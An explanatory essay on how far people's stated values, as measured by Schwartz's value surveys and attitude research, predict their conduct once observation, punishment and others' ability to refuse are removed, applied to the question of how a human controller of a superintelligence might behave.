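# Stated Moral Values and Conduct Without External Constraints

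## What does it mean to remove the constraints on a person's conduct?

A stated value is a goal or principle that a person calls important, usually in answer to a survey. People in nearly every country rank kindness and fairness above power. But they give those answers while living under external constraints, such as neighbours, employers, courts and rivals, which limit what they do whatever their values are. Internal constraints, such as concern for others, conscience and the wish to think well of oneself, stay with a person in any setting. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how much decent behaviour would survive on internal constraints alone. Psychologists and economists have since run experiments on the question, and writers on artificial intelligence now raise it about whoever might control a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every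 kind of thinking.

The best-known early treatment is the story of the ring of Gyges in Book II of Plato's *The Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. Glaucon tells Socrates about a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia who finds a gold ring on a corpse and discovers that turning its setting towards the inside of his hand makes him invisible. He then arranges to be sent to the court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

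Glaucon imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, to see where desire leads them. He predicts that both would steal from the market, enter any house they liked and kill or free whom they pleased, so that nobody could tell them apart by their acts. On this view, people behave justly only because they lack the power to do otherwise. They would most like to do wrong without being punished, and they most fear being wronged without being able to take revenge, so they agree on laws as a compromise. A man with the ring has no reason to keep to that agreement. Glaucon does not believe this himself, but he says he hears it on all sides and has never heard anyone refute it properly.

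Glaucon adds that if a man had the ring and never misused it, onlookers would privately think him an idiot, yet they would praise him "to one another's faces" for fear of suffering injustice themselves. This matters for surveys, because public praise of justice would then result from external constraint and be poor evidence of what the speaker would do with the ring. His brother Adeimantus complains that parents recommend justice to their children for the sake of reputation. If they had taught that injustice is the greatest evil a soul can contain, he says, each person would have become "his own watchman". Adeimantus also allows for exceptions that Glaucon's story rules out, since he thinks a few people hate injustice by some divine gift or because they have attained knowledge of the truth.

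Socrates's reply takes up most of the remaining books. He argues that justice is a kind of health of the soul, in which reason governs appetite and the love of honour, and that injustice damages the person who commits it whether or not anyone finds out. In Book IX he says that the wrongdoer who escapes detection "only gets worse" (Project Gutenberg translation). In Book X he concludes that a man should do what is just whether or not he has the ring.

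This argument is about what is good for people, which is not enough to predict what they will do. According to the article *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates offers no real argument that people with well-ordered souls refrain from unjust acts. The most charitable reading treats the claim as a bold empirical hypothesis, which "an army of psychologists" would have to check. Plato seems to have expected many people to fail to act justly. In the myth that closes the dialogue, souls choose their next lives, and the soul with the first pick immediately takes the greatest tyranny, without noticing that as tyrant he will devour his own children. He had come from heaven after a life in a well-ordered state, but he had been virtuous out of habit.

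### Observation, punishment and refusal

The shepherd loses his constraints in stages. While he is invisible, he has anonymity, because nobody can trace an act to him. Once he is king, he no longer needs the ring. His subjects can see what he does, but he has impunity because no court will punish him. He also has unchecked authority, because his subjects cannot refuse his orders, resist him or remove him.

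The three conditions often occur together, but not always. A shopper who walks away from an unattended farm stall without paying has anonymity but no authority over anyone. An official whose cousin runs the prosecutor's office may have impunity even though the whole town talks about the bribes. The commandant of a remote prison camp whose superiors never ask questions has authority over the prisoners but is not anonymous, since they know who he is. Findings about one condition therefore need not apply to another, and an experiment on anonymous giving, for instance, is weak evidence about how commandants behave.

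A simple model of a choice makes the differences exact. Suppose that a person looks over the set *A* of acts open to them and picks the act *a* with the highest value of

U(a) = G(a) + w·B(a) + S(a) + p·R(a) − q·F(a)

Here G is the person's own gain, B is the effect on other people's welfare, and w is the weight the person puts on that effect. The weight is 0 for someone indifferent to others, 1 for someone who cares about strangers as much as about themselves, and negative for someone who enjoys other people's suffering. S is the effect on self-image. R is the effect on reputation if others see the act, and p is the chance that they do. F is the punishment, and q is the chance of receiving it. Most of these terms come from *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006). Its theory combines differences in altruism and greed between people with a concern for reputation or self-respect.

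Suppose a woman finds a wallet containing $100 and the owner's address. Keeping it brings her 100. The owner loses 100, but she gives that loss a weight of 0.3, so it counts as −30. Feeling like a thief counts as −40. The embarrassment of being seen would count as −80, and she puts the chance at one half, which makes −40. She also sees a one-in-ten chance of a $300 fine, which makes −30. The total for keeping the wallet is −40, against 0 for returning it, so she returns it. If the police stop pursuing such cases, the total rises to −10 and she still returns it. If nobody can ever know, it rises to +30 and she keeps it. A woman who gave the owner's loss a weight of 0.8 would return the wallet even then, because her total would be −20.

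| Condition | Reputation (p·R) | Punishment (q·F) | Set of possible acts (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | counts | counts | narrow, since others can refuse |
| Anonymity | zero | zero, as a rule | about the same |
| Impunity | counts | zero | about the same |
| Unchecked authority | weak or distorted | zero | much wider |

G, w·B and S remain in every row. In these terms, Glaucon claims that once reputation and punishment are gone, w·B and S are too small in anyone to outweigh a large G. Socrates's view is harder to fit into the formula, because he holds that wrongdoing damages the soul even if the wrongdoer never notices, whereas S covers only what the person feels. Someone who doesn't notice the damage would act just as Glaucon expects.

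Unlike the other two conditions, authority changes which acts are available to a person as well as what the person stands to lose by each. The woman with the wallet could not have made its owner hand over his savings by ordering him to, and she could not have ended a famine. A ruler can do both. When helping takes very little from the ruler, even a tiny concern for others is enough to motivate it. If the weight w on other people's welfare is 0.001, an act that leaves the ruler 10 worse off and others 1,000,000 better off has a net value to the ruler of +990. But the same weight gives almost no protection to people whose submission or labour the ruler wants for its own sake.

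For simplicity, the formula adds the terms as if they were independent, but Bénabou and Tirole argue that they are not. A reward or a threat casts doubt on the motive behind a good deed, so a person who helps under threat of a fine earns less credit, from others and in their own eyes, than one who helps freely. Incentives can therefore crowd out some of the good conduct they were meant to encourage, sometimes more than they add. Removing a punishment may then strengthen S or R while it sets F to zero.

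### Constraints that make conduct worse

External constraints can also push people towards harm. In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers for what he described as a study of learning. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know that. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 volunteers. In the baseline version, where volunteers could hear the man cry out from the next room, 25 of 40 went to the maximum of 450 volts. When the experimenter let the volunteer choose the shock, 1 of 40 did. When he gave his instructions and then left, 9 of 40 did. In other versions, actors posed as fellow volunteers, and 29 of 40 volunteers went to the maximum when the actors urged obedience,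 compared with 4 of 40 when the actors refused to go on.

Each version had only 20 or 40 volunteers, so the smaller differences are unreliable, but a gap between 25 and 1 is too large to be due to chance. The restraint of the volunteers who chose the shocks themselves is good evidence about the effect of orders. It is much weaker evidence about how people treat a helpless stranger when nobody is looking, because a scientist was still in the room.

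The pressure in these experiments was mild. The experimenter had no means of punishing anyone, and on one interpretation the volunteers mostly feared a confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, report that about 11 per cent of participants went to the end in versions of Milgram's experiment where they could stop without confronting the experimenter, compared with about 55 per cent in versions where they could not. In their own shortened experiment, which ended at a supposed 150 volts, 36 of 40 participants in the standard role pressed every switch, although the researchers had told them at least three times that they could leave and keep their pay. Peers with no authority can exert similar pressure. According to *The power of social influence*, a recent replication of Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s,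 about 35 per cent of Asch's subjects on average went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line.

The formula covers these cases without a new term, because the penalty falls on the decent act. Refusing the experimenter leads to an ugly scene, and giving the right answer brings embarrassment. Fear of rivals works in the same way. A ruler whom others could overthrow has a reason to jail possible successors before they move, and that reason would disappear if nobody could overthrow him. So for each constraint, it is an open question whether conduct would get better or worse without it.

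### From shared values to a trustworthy controller

A controller is a person or small group whose instructions a superintelligence obeys. Inferring from the value surveys that a controller would probably treat everyone else well takes five steps.

1. People nearly everywhere share the same leading values, with kindness and fairness ahead of power.
2. These values guide what people do, as well as what they say.
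3. They go on guiding people when nobody watches, nobody punishes and nobody can refuse.
4. The controller resembles the people who answered the surveys.
5. The pattern still holds at the scale of a superintelligence, where one person's choices could reach everyone alive.

Any of the five steps can be false even if the others are true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. If a step were false, the argument would no longer support its conclusion, but this would not show that the controller would behave badly. Someone might have other grounds for optimism, such as the view that most cruelty in history came from fear and scarcity.

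The claim of resemblance looks open to doubt even before any experiment, because surveys sample the public and whoever gains control will not be chosen at random. This is a selection effect, a difference that comes from who ends up in a position rather than from what the position does to them. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that people vary enormously in kindness, and that those willing to seize power are more likely than others to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). The point applies fully to someone who takes control by a coup. It applies less to an elected official or a company founder who comes to hold the same power without having planned to, though elections and careers select people too.

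The effect of scale is harder to test because no human has ever held such power. Most of the experiments involve only a few dollars. Writers on AI disagree about whether a controller whose power was secure would be kinder or worse than past rulers.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence on these steps is reported as either a correlation or the variance explained. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things go together across people, from −1 to 1. Suppose people rate how much they value helping others, and researchers count the hours each of them volunteers. If hours rise by the same amount with each extra point in the ratings, *r* is 1. If the ratings don't help predict the hours, *r* is 0. Squaring *r* gives the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in hours that is associated with the ratings. The textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* gives the example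 of an *r* of 0.5, which corresponds to 25 per cent of the variance.

Squaring a correlation can make a relationship look more trivial than it is. An r of 0.3 explains only 9 per cent of the variance. Yet if both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 in 100 people with above-average ratings will also volunteer more than average, compared with 50 in 100 if ratings were no guide. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call squaring correlations misleading. They judge that even a reliably estimated r of 0.05 is very small for explaining a single event but may have real consequences before long, as events add up. A controller would be one person making a great many decisions, so the survey might be little help in predicting any one of them and still be useful for predicting their combined effect.

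A correlation also doesn't measure how well people behave overall. If everyone in a town prized honesty and nobody stole, there would be no differences to correlate. A town of thieves could still produce a strong correlation if those who prized honesty least stole the most.

The other statistic, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person is from their group's average. If people give $5 on average when others are watching and $4 when alone, and the standard deviation is $2, then *d* is 0.5. Assuming bell curves again, the groups would overlap enough that about 31 in 100 of the watched people would give less than the average person who was alone.

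## Which values do people everywhere say they hold, and what do the surveys measure?

Most of the evidence that people everywhere put kindness ahead of power comes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and his colleagues. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that guide people's lives across many situations and vary in importance. He distinguishes ten: benevolence, universalism, self-direction, security, conformity, tradition, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and power. He thinks they arise from people's bodily needs, their need to coordinate with others and the need of groups to survive. Researchers in 18 countries added values they thought were missing from the list, and every addition fitted one of the ten.

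Acting on one value often gets in the way of another. Someone who seeks success may gain authority but have little time to help a friend. Schwartz therefore arranges the values in a circle, with values that have similar motives next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Power and achievement lie across from benevolence and universalism, which both concern other people's welfare. Benevolence covers only those with whom a person has frequent contact, such as family and friends, while universalism covers everyone, as well as nature.

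Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* describes two questionnaires. In the older one, the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate more than 50 items, such as "social justice", as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Many people with little schooling found this too abstract, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, whose questions do not use the word "values". Respondents read short descriptions of a person, for example someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things, and choose one of six answers from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

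The two questionnaires give similar results for groups but less similar results for individuals. Among 200 Israeli students, the average ratings of the ten values on one questionnaire correlated at 0.95 with those on the other. But when Schwartz compared individual students' scores on the two, the correlation was 0.60 for power and only 0.44 for conformity.

Some people call nearly everything important, while others use the middle of the scale. Researchers usually correct for this, for instance by subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's scores. Schwartz does this because he thinks people act on trade-offs between values, so only relative importance matters. But the correction can give identical scores to a person who cares intensely about everything and a person who cares mildly about everything.

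### The common ranking

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared ratings from 63 nations, collected with the older questionnaire between 1988 and 1998. They gave most weight to representative or nearly representative samples of adults from 13 nations, though some of these samples covered only a narrow group. The Chinese sample consisted of 208 factory workers in Shanghai, and the South African one of 249 employed white people in a single town. Schwartz and Bardi then checked the results against about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54.

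| Value | Aim | Adults, 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | welfare of people close to one | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | welfare of all people and of nature | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | safety and stability | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking norms | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
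| Achievement | success by social standards | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | pleasure | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | excitement and novelty | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | respect for custom and religion | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | status, and control over people and resources | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Benevolence ranked first and power last in all three sets. Schwartz and Bardi call this shared order the pan-cultural value hierarchy. Power still averaged about 2.4, well above zero, so people on the whole treat it as a minor goal rather than reject it.

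To measure agreement, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each sample's ten averages, one for each value, with those of the other samples. Each correlation compares ten pairs of averages and does not measure differences between individuals. The correlations averaged 0.92 for the 13 nations, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students, and 83 per cent of samples reached at least 0.80. The lowest was 0.57, for students in Uganda.

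In all the black African samples, conformity ranked first and self-direction ranked unusually low. Students in Fiji and the Philippines gave similar answers. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that people who grow up in large, crowded households need obedience and restraint to get along, though they note that answers from a few of these samples were unreliable. This exception to the usual ranking matters because Schwartz holds that benevolence gives people an inner motive to cooperate, whereas conformity leads them to cooperate to avoid bad outcomes for themselves, a reason they would lose if they had nothing to fear from others.

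Groups whose ratings correlate highly can still differ widely on particular values. The ratings of American students correlated at 0.89 with those of students elsewhere, yet the Americans ranked universalism seventh, behind achievement, pleasure and even security. Schwartz and Bardi conclude that these students cared much less about strangers than is typical.

Recent surveys find power at the bottom more consistently than they find benevolence at the top. In *On being better than average in values*, Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 993 adults in the United States, China and Malaysia. Power came last in all three countries, but benevolence came first only in the United States, while the Chinese and Malaysians put security first. *Values as motivating factors for representatives of generation Z* found that young Czechs and Slovaks rated benevolence and universalism highest, and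 conformity and power low.

### Why societies would teach this ranking

Schwartz and Bardi explain this ranking by what societies need to function. Most importantly, people in families and other close groups need to support one another, so parents and teachers instil benevolence early and often. Groups rely on helpful behaviour "even in the absence of real or threatened sanctions", so the motive has to become part of the person. Groups also need productive work and new ideas, which self-direction encourages. They have to allow their members some pleasure and ambition, or people would stop contributing. Power comes last because those who pursue it often harm or exploit others, although groups tolerate some of it to motivate effort and to justify hierarchy. Schwartz and Bardi present this as a plausible theory and say there is no definitive evidence for it.

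A controller might not depend on any society, but if the theory is right, someone who absorbed benevolence as a child would probably keep it, much as a person who grew up poor may go on saving after becoming rich. The parents taught the value because the group needed it, but that isn't why the child holds it. Schwartz and Bardi also cite self-determination theory, which holds that people find close relationships satisfying in themselves, unlike money, fame or power. If so, a controller would still enjoy being kind to friends and family.

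The theory gives less reason for optimism about how a controller would treat strangers. Schwartz and Bardi argue that universalism is useful mainly when people have to deal with others they do not readily identify with, for example at school or work, and that it may even threaten a group's solidarity during conflicts with outsiders. A controller would not have to deal with outsiders at all. Similarly, societies discourage the pursuit of power because it damages relationships that people need, but a controller might not need those relationships.

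Values also change with circumstances. According to Schwartz, people usually come to care more about goals they can easily attain, but power and security are exceptions. People who suffer hardship and upheaval rate them higher than people who live in comfort do. A secure controller might therefore care less about power than a threatened one would. But a low rating from someone who already has plenty of power would be weak evidence that they would give it up. The finding also comes from comparing ordinary people in hardship with those in comfort, so it may not apply to people with unchecked authority.

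### Morals in the ethnographic record

Anthropologists' accounts of how communities judge behaviour provide evidence that does not depend on questionnaires. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) examines such accounts for 60 societies from every region of the world. The researchers theorised that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and so predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property.

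They collected 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources and marked whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Of the 962 resulting judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception concerned the Chuuk, a Pacific island people who, according to one ethnographer, admired open theft because it shows that the thief is not afraid. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk present respect for property as good. The average society had evidence for four or five of the seven behaviours, and fairness in dividing resources was the rarest. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) used software to analyse texts from 256 societies and again found most of the seven in most societies.

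This is strong evidence against the idea that moral codes vary without limit. But not all the behaviours that people approve of everywhere are kind. Curry and colleagues' coding rules for family, group and reciprocity include avenging a relative's death, favouring one's own group and going to war to defend it. The property entry specifies not stealing "from your group at least". The respect entry covers what people owe to those above them, and no entry deals specifically with what a chief owes to subordinates.

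The theory's account of fairness is also uncomfortable when applied to a controller. Curry and colleagues draw on game theory, the mathematics of how people's choices affect one another. One solution it offers to a dispute is to divide the goods in proportion to each side's bargaining power. Two equally strong parties get equal shares, so someone with all the bargaining power would owe the others almost nothing. People who have learned to share equally might still do so after gaining more power, since the theory concerns how the rule arose and not how each person applies it. But if the purpose of morality is cooperation, it is less clear what moral duties someone with no need to cooperate would have.

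### How much individuals differ

National averages don't show how much people within a country differ. On the six-point scale that Elster and colleagues used, the 361 Americans gave power an average of 2.99, roughly "a little like me", with a standard deviation of 1.27. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 21 in 100 averaged 4 ("somewhat like me") or more. Benevolence averaged 5.06, with a standard deviation of 0.80, so on the same assumption about 9 in 100 fell below 4. In a country of 300 million people, even 1 in 100 is 3 million. Because of the selection effect, minorities of this size may matter more than the national average.

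### Answers that cost nothing

People can call kindness important in a survey without giving anything up, so their answers are open to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. In *Value priorities and social desirability*, Schwartz, Verkasalo and colleagues (1997) tested for this bias by giving 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish students a value survey and a standard scale of socially desirable answering. They reasoned that if the bias distorted the ratings, people with a strong wish to look good would rate all values as more important and would match their ratings to those of people around them. They found weak evidence for the first distortion and none for the second.

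However, people who scored high on that scale tended to rate benevolence, conformity, security and tradition higher, and power and achievement lower. Schwartz and colleagues regard this as a real difference in values, because people who need approval have good reason to care about social harmony. Their interpretation is reasonable for studying what people value now, but it is less helpful for predicting conduct without external constraints, because a concern for harmony that comes from needing approval might fade once that need is gone.

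Correlations reflect only differences between people, so this method would also miss a bias that everyone shared. Elster and colleagues designed their study for another purpose, but it offers a way to look for such a bias. They asked people to rate both themselves and most other people. Americans rated themselves 2.99 on power and most others 4.07. When a second American sample rated themselves first and other people ten weeks later, the gap was just as wide (2.75 and 3.97).

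If these samples resemble the public, people's ratings of themselves and of others cannot both be accurate, since everyone is one of the "others" in someone else's answer. Elster and colleagues believe that the self-ratings are mostly genuine and that people misjudge strangers, because people remember the times they lived up to their own values and notice when others break the rules. Their data do not rule out the opposite explanation, that people judge strangers about right and flatter themselves. In that case the bias would be large, since benevolence leads power by 2.07 points in the Americans' self-ratings but by only 0.47 in their ratings of others. Benevolence still leads power in the ratings of others in the American, Chinese and Malaysian samples, so a bias of this size would shrink the gap without reversing it.

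Some psychologists have tried to get around self-presentation by measuring reaction times. In an Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. If participants are quicker when words about power share a key with words meaning "important" than with words meaning "unimportant", researchers infer that they associate power with importance. In *The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values*, 73 volunteers gave the usual ranking on a questionnaire, with benevolence at the top and power at the bottom, but their reaction times showed no clear preference between self-serving and other-regarding values.

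The volunteers also completed a scale of impression management, the deliberate effort to present a good image. Agreeing with the item "I always obey laws, even if I'm unlikely to get caught" raises the score. High scorers rated benevolence and universalism higher on the questionnaire and power and achievement lower, but their reaction times showed no such pattern.

Earlier reaction-time studies disagree with each other. In one from 2017, participants linked importance more closely with power and achievement than with universalism and benevolence, while another from the same year found universalism ahead of power. People might also link power with importance because power matters in the world, not because they want it. These studies are too few and too mixed to overturn the questionnaire results, but they give some reason to think the questionnaires overstate how far ahead kindness is.

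### The same ranking with different weights

A ranking shows the order of a person's values but not how much of one they would give up for another.

| Value | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 10 | 10 |
| Self-direction | 4 | 9 |
| Pleasure | 3 | 8 |
| Power | 1 | 7 |

Ruth and Daniel rank three values in the same order but rate them differently. Ruth rates benevolence 10, independence 4 and pleasure 3, while Daniel rates them 10, 9 and 8. Suppose a friend of both will lose her flat unless someone lends her a month's rent, and each of them adds up the ratings of the values on either side and chooses the larger total. If the loan would only mean cancelling a holiday, both lend the money, because benevolence outweighs pleasure for Ruth (10 to 3) and for Daniel (10 to 8). If it would also mean putting off a long-held plan to leave a dull job and work independently, Ruth still lends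 it (10 to 7), but Daniel refuses (10 to 17).

Ruth's four ratings correlate with Daniel's at 0.93, slightly above the average of 0.92 that Schwartz and Bardi found among their 13 nations. So two people, or two countries, can agree this closely and still make opposite choices when kindness requires a large sacrifice. The ratings contain more information than the ranking, since they show that Daniel's values lie close together. But a point on the scale doesn't correspond to any particular amount of money, work or harm to someone else. We could not predict from Daniel's ratings what he would do if he had to choose between a stranger's life and his own career.

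In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. Here too, the order of preferences was the same in every country, but their strength varied substantially.

Choices between specific amounts come closer to measuring weights. Nezlek (2024), in *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*, asked American students to divide points between themselves and an imaginary stranger in nine choices, and then to complete a values questionnaire. The instructions gave this example:

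- 500 points for oneself and 500 for the stranger
- 550 for oneself and 300 for the stranger
- 500 for oneself and 100 for the stranger

A person who takes the equal split instead of the 550 gives up 50 points so that the stranger gains 200. If only the points matter, the formula from the previous section implies that a person will do this when the weight *w* they put on the stranger's gain is more than 0.25. Someone who prefers the last option must have a negative weight, because it makes the stranger worse off and gives the chooser no extra points.

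Nezlek classified 1,655 students who were consistent in how they divided points between themselves and a stranger. About 70 per cent favoured options like an equal split, 23 per cent maximised their own points, and 7 per cent tried to get as far ahead of the stranger as possible. The first group rated universalism higher and power lower than the others did, but the differences were small. All three groups, including the 123 students who tried to get ahead, rated benevolence highest of the ten values on average.

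Schwartz's benevolence items concern friends and people close by, so someone indifferent to strangers could still rate them highly. Nezlek had anticipated this and added two items about people in general, including one describing someone who is kind to people "whether he knows them or not". All three groups rated these higher than the original two. The points were imaginary, and some students may have treated the choices as a game they were supposed to win. But if the choices reflect how the students would treat a stranger, their answers about kindness would not have identified those who put no positive weight on the stranger's gain.

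## How well do stated values predict everyday conduct?

In the early 1930s, when many Americans were hostile to Chinese people, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and auto camps, and only one turned them away. Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to the owner to ask whether the establishment would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no. Many psychologists later took this as evidence that attitudes, meaning how favourably people regard something, do little to guide conduct.

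LaPiere's study has obvious flaws. *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* (Frymier and Nadler, 2017) points out that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. The staff may have wanted the money or disliked making a fuss, and the presence of a white companion may have changed how they behaved. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that psychologists misread LaPiere's purpose. He used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, and he wanted to show that questionnaires measure it poorly. *Not all attitudes are created equal* (Sechrest, 2010) quotes his remark that social attitudes "are seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation".

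The staff behaved better than the letters suggested, probably partly because they needed the money or wanted to avoid a scene. A hotel keeper without those concerns might have done what the letter said. So when statements and conduct disagree, conduct isn't always the better guide to what a person would do without external constraints.

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies of attitudes towards ethnic groups, jobs, breastfeeding and other subjects. Some correlations between attitudes and conduct reached 0.60, but most were much lower and some were close to zero. He concluded that attitudes probably have little or no relationship to what people do. Critics replied that most of the studies he reviewed took place in laboratories, and that attitudes towards political candidates predict votes well. A later review, *Attitudes and behavior*, concluded that most studies find a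 real relationship, but that it is too weak for researchers to ask people about their attitudes instead of measuring their conduct.

### Broad values and single acts

*Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, offered an explanation for the weak correlations. Any act involves an action, a target, a context and a time, and they found strong correlations only in studies where the attitude and the conduct matched on at least the action and the target. LaPiere had compared answers about Chinese guests in general with the reception of one particular couple accompanied by a white man.

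In a study of 244 women that Frymier and Nadler describe, attitudes predicted behaviour better the more specific they were. The researchers measured four attitudes and then recorded which women used birth control pills over the next two years. Pill use correlated at only 0.08 with attitudes towards birth control in general, 0.32 with attitudes towards the pills, 0.53 with attitudes towards using them and 0.57 with attitudes towards using them in the next two years.

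Schwartz's values are far broader than the most general of these attitudes, so they should predict single acts badly, though they may do better with a broad pattern of conduct. *The influence of attitudes on behavior* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 2005) calls this the principle of aggregation. Someone who cares about the environment may recycle, buy local food or walk to work, and it is easier to predict how much they will do overall than which of these they will do.

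The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a value correlates at *r* with each of *n* acts, and the acts correlate with one another at *c*. The correlation between the value and the total is then

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

If a stated value correlates at 0.2 with each act, and the acts correlate at 0.1 with one another, the value correlates at 0.38 with the sum of 5 acts and at 0.53 with the sum of 20. The correlation with the sum never exceeds 0.63, however many acts are added, because the acts also share causes other than the value.

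Aggregating behavior over many occasions does little to help predict a single irreversible decision, such as whether a controller gives up power. Surveys of basic values also don't match such a decision on any of Ajzen and Fishbein's four elements (action, target, context and time).

A question about a specific decision matches conduct more closely than a question about general values, but the person answering may never have faced that decision. Regan and Fazio studied the effect of experience during a housing shortage at Cornell University, when some first-year students had to sleep on cots in dormitory lounges and others only heard about the problem. The two groups held similar attitudes, but the students who had slept in the lounges were more willing to act on them, for example by signing a petition or joining a committee.

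### Which values show in conduct

*Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) examined how all ten values relate to common, recurrent conduct. People rated how often they did things that express each value, such as keeping holiday customs for tradition, and others who knew them also rated their conduct. The correlations were strong for two values, moderate for four and marginal for the other four. The last column of the table gives the average importance of each group of values, calculated from the ratings by adults in 13 nations in the previous section.

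| Link with conduct | Values | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | stimulation, tradition | 3.0 |
| Moderate | hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction | 3.7 |
| Marginal | security, conformity, achievement, benevolence | 4.3 |

People rate benevolence highest of all values, but it is among the weakest predictors of how one person's conduct will differ from another's. Research on attitudes shows a similar pattern. Wallace (1993), in *The behavior in attitude-behavior consistency*, combined 240 studies and found an average correlation of 0.42 between attitudes and behavior, but attitudes were better at predicting whether people would approach or avoid something than whether they would help or harm.

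Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms cause some values to be more closely linked to conduct than others. When people feel strong pressure to do something, they do it whether or not they care about the value behind it. The averages in the table fit this explanation if people feel most pressure to act on the values that their society prizes most. Power does not fit, since it has the lowest average but only a moderate link with conduct.

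The formula from the first section shows how norms could hide values. Suppose helping a neighbour leaves the helper 20 worse off and the neighbour 50 better off. Anna, Ben and Carla put weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the neighbour's welfare, so the neighbour's gain is worth 5 to Anna, 25 to Ben and 45 to Carla. If nothing else counted, Anna would refuse and the others would help. Now suppose helping also brings a gain in reputation worth 25. All three would help, and nobody could tell from their conduct that Anna cares little about the neighbour.

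If the pressure disappeared, the three would behave differently, and their values would better predict who helped because Anna would stop helping. So even if values guide people more when norms fall away, people won't necessarily behave better, though their conduct will depend more on which values they really hold.

### Does conduct follow values more closely when pressure is low?

The best evidence that stated values predict conduct comes from research on attitudes. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) pooled 797 studies and found an average correlation of 0.41 between attitudes and conduct when social pressure and the difficulty of the act were both average. When both were one standard deviation above average, the correlation fell to 0.30. If the trend is linear, it would be about 0.52 when both were one standard deviation below average. That estimate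 may apply well to someone with unchecked authority, who would face little social pressure and find most acts easy. But a correlation of 0.52 would still leave almost three-quarters of the variance in conduct unexplained.

*Perceived significant others values* draws the same conclusion from Bardi and Schwartz's work. It also cites cross-cultural research in which valuing other people's welfare was more strongly associated with helpful conduct in individualistic societies, where people have more room to follow their own views.

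There is also a simpler reason why benevolence might predict badly. Most people rate it high, so their ratings differ little, and small differences in ratings can't account for much of the difference in conduct. Suppose that conduct changes by *b* for each extra point in the rating, that the ratings have a standard deviation of *s*, and that all other influences on conduct have a standard deviation of *e*. The correlation is then

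bs / √(b²s² + e²)

Among the Americans Elster and colleagues surveyed, *s* was 1.27 for power and 0.80 for benevolence. If the correlation for power were 0.5, and *b* and *e* were the same for both values, the correlation for benevolence would be 0.34. The calculation does not involve norms, so removing them would not raise this figure. Both explanations could be partly right, but nobody has measured the values and conduct of enough people free of norms to show how much each contributes.

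### Trade-offs and strong commitments

An act that serves one value may work against another. In *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior*, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) studied 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States, and asked both the participants and their partners about the participants' conduct. They found that people were more likely to act in a certain way if they valued what the act expressed, and less likely if they valued what it would sacrifice. Someone's rating of benevolence is therefore more informative when considered with their rating of power.

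Combining ratings of two opposing values probably predicts conduct only modestly better than using one rating. Suppose that ratings of benevolence correlate with a kind act at 0.25, ratings of power correlate with it at −0.25, and the two ratings correlate with each other at −0.3. Subtracting each person's power score from their benevolence score, on a common scale, gives a score that correlates with the act at about 0.31. The gain is small because people who score high on one value tend to score low on the other.

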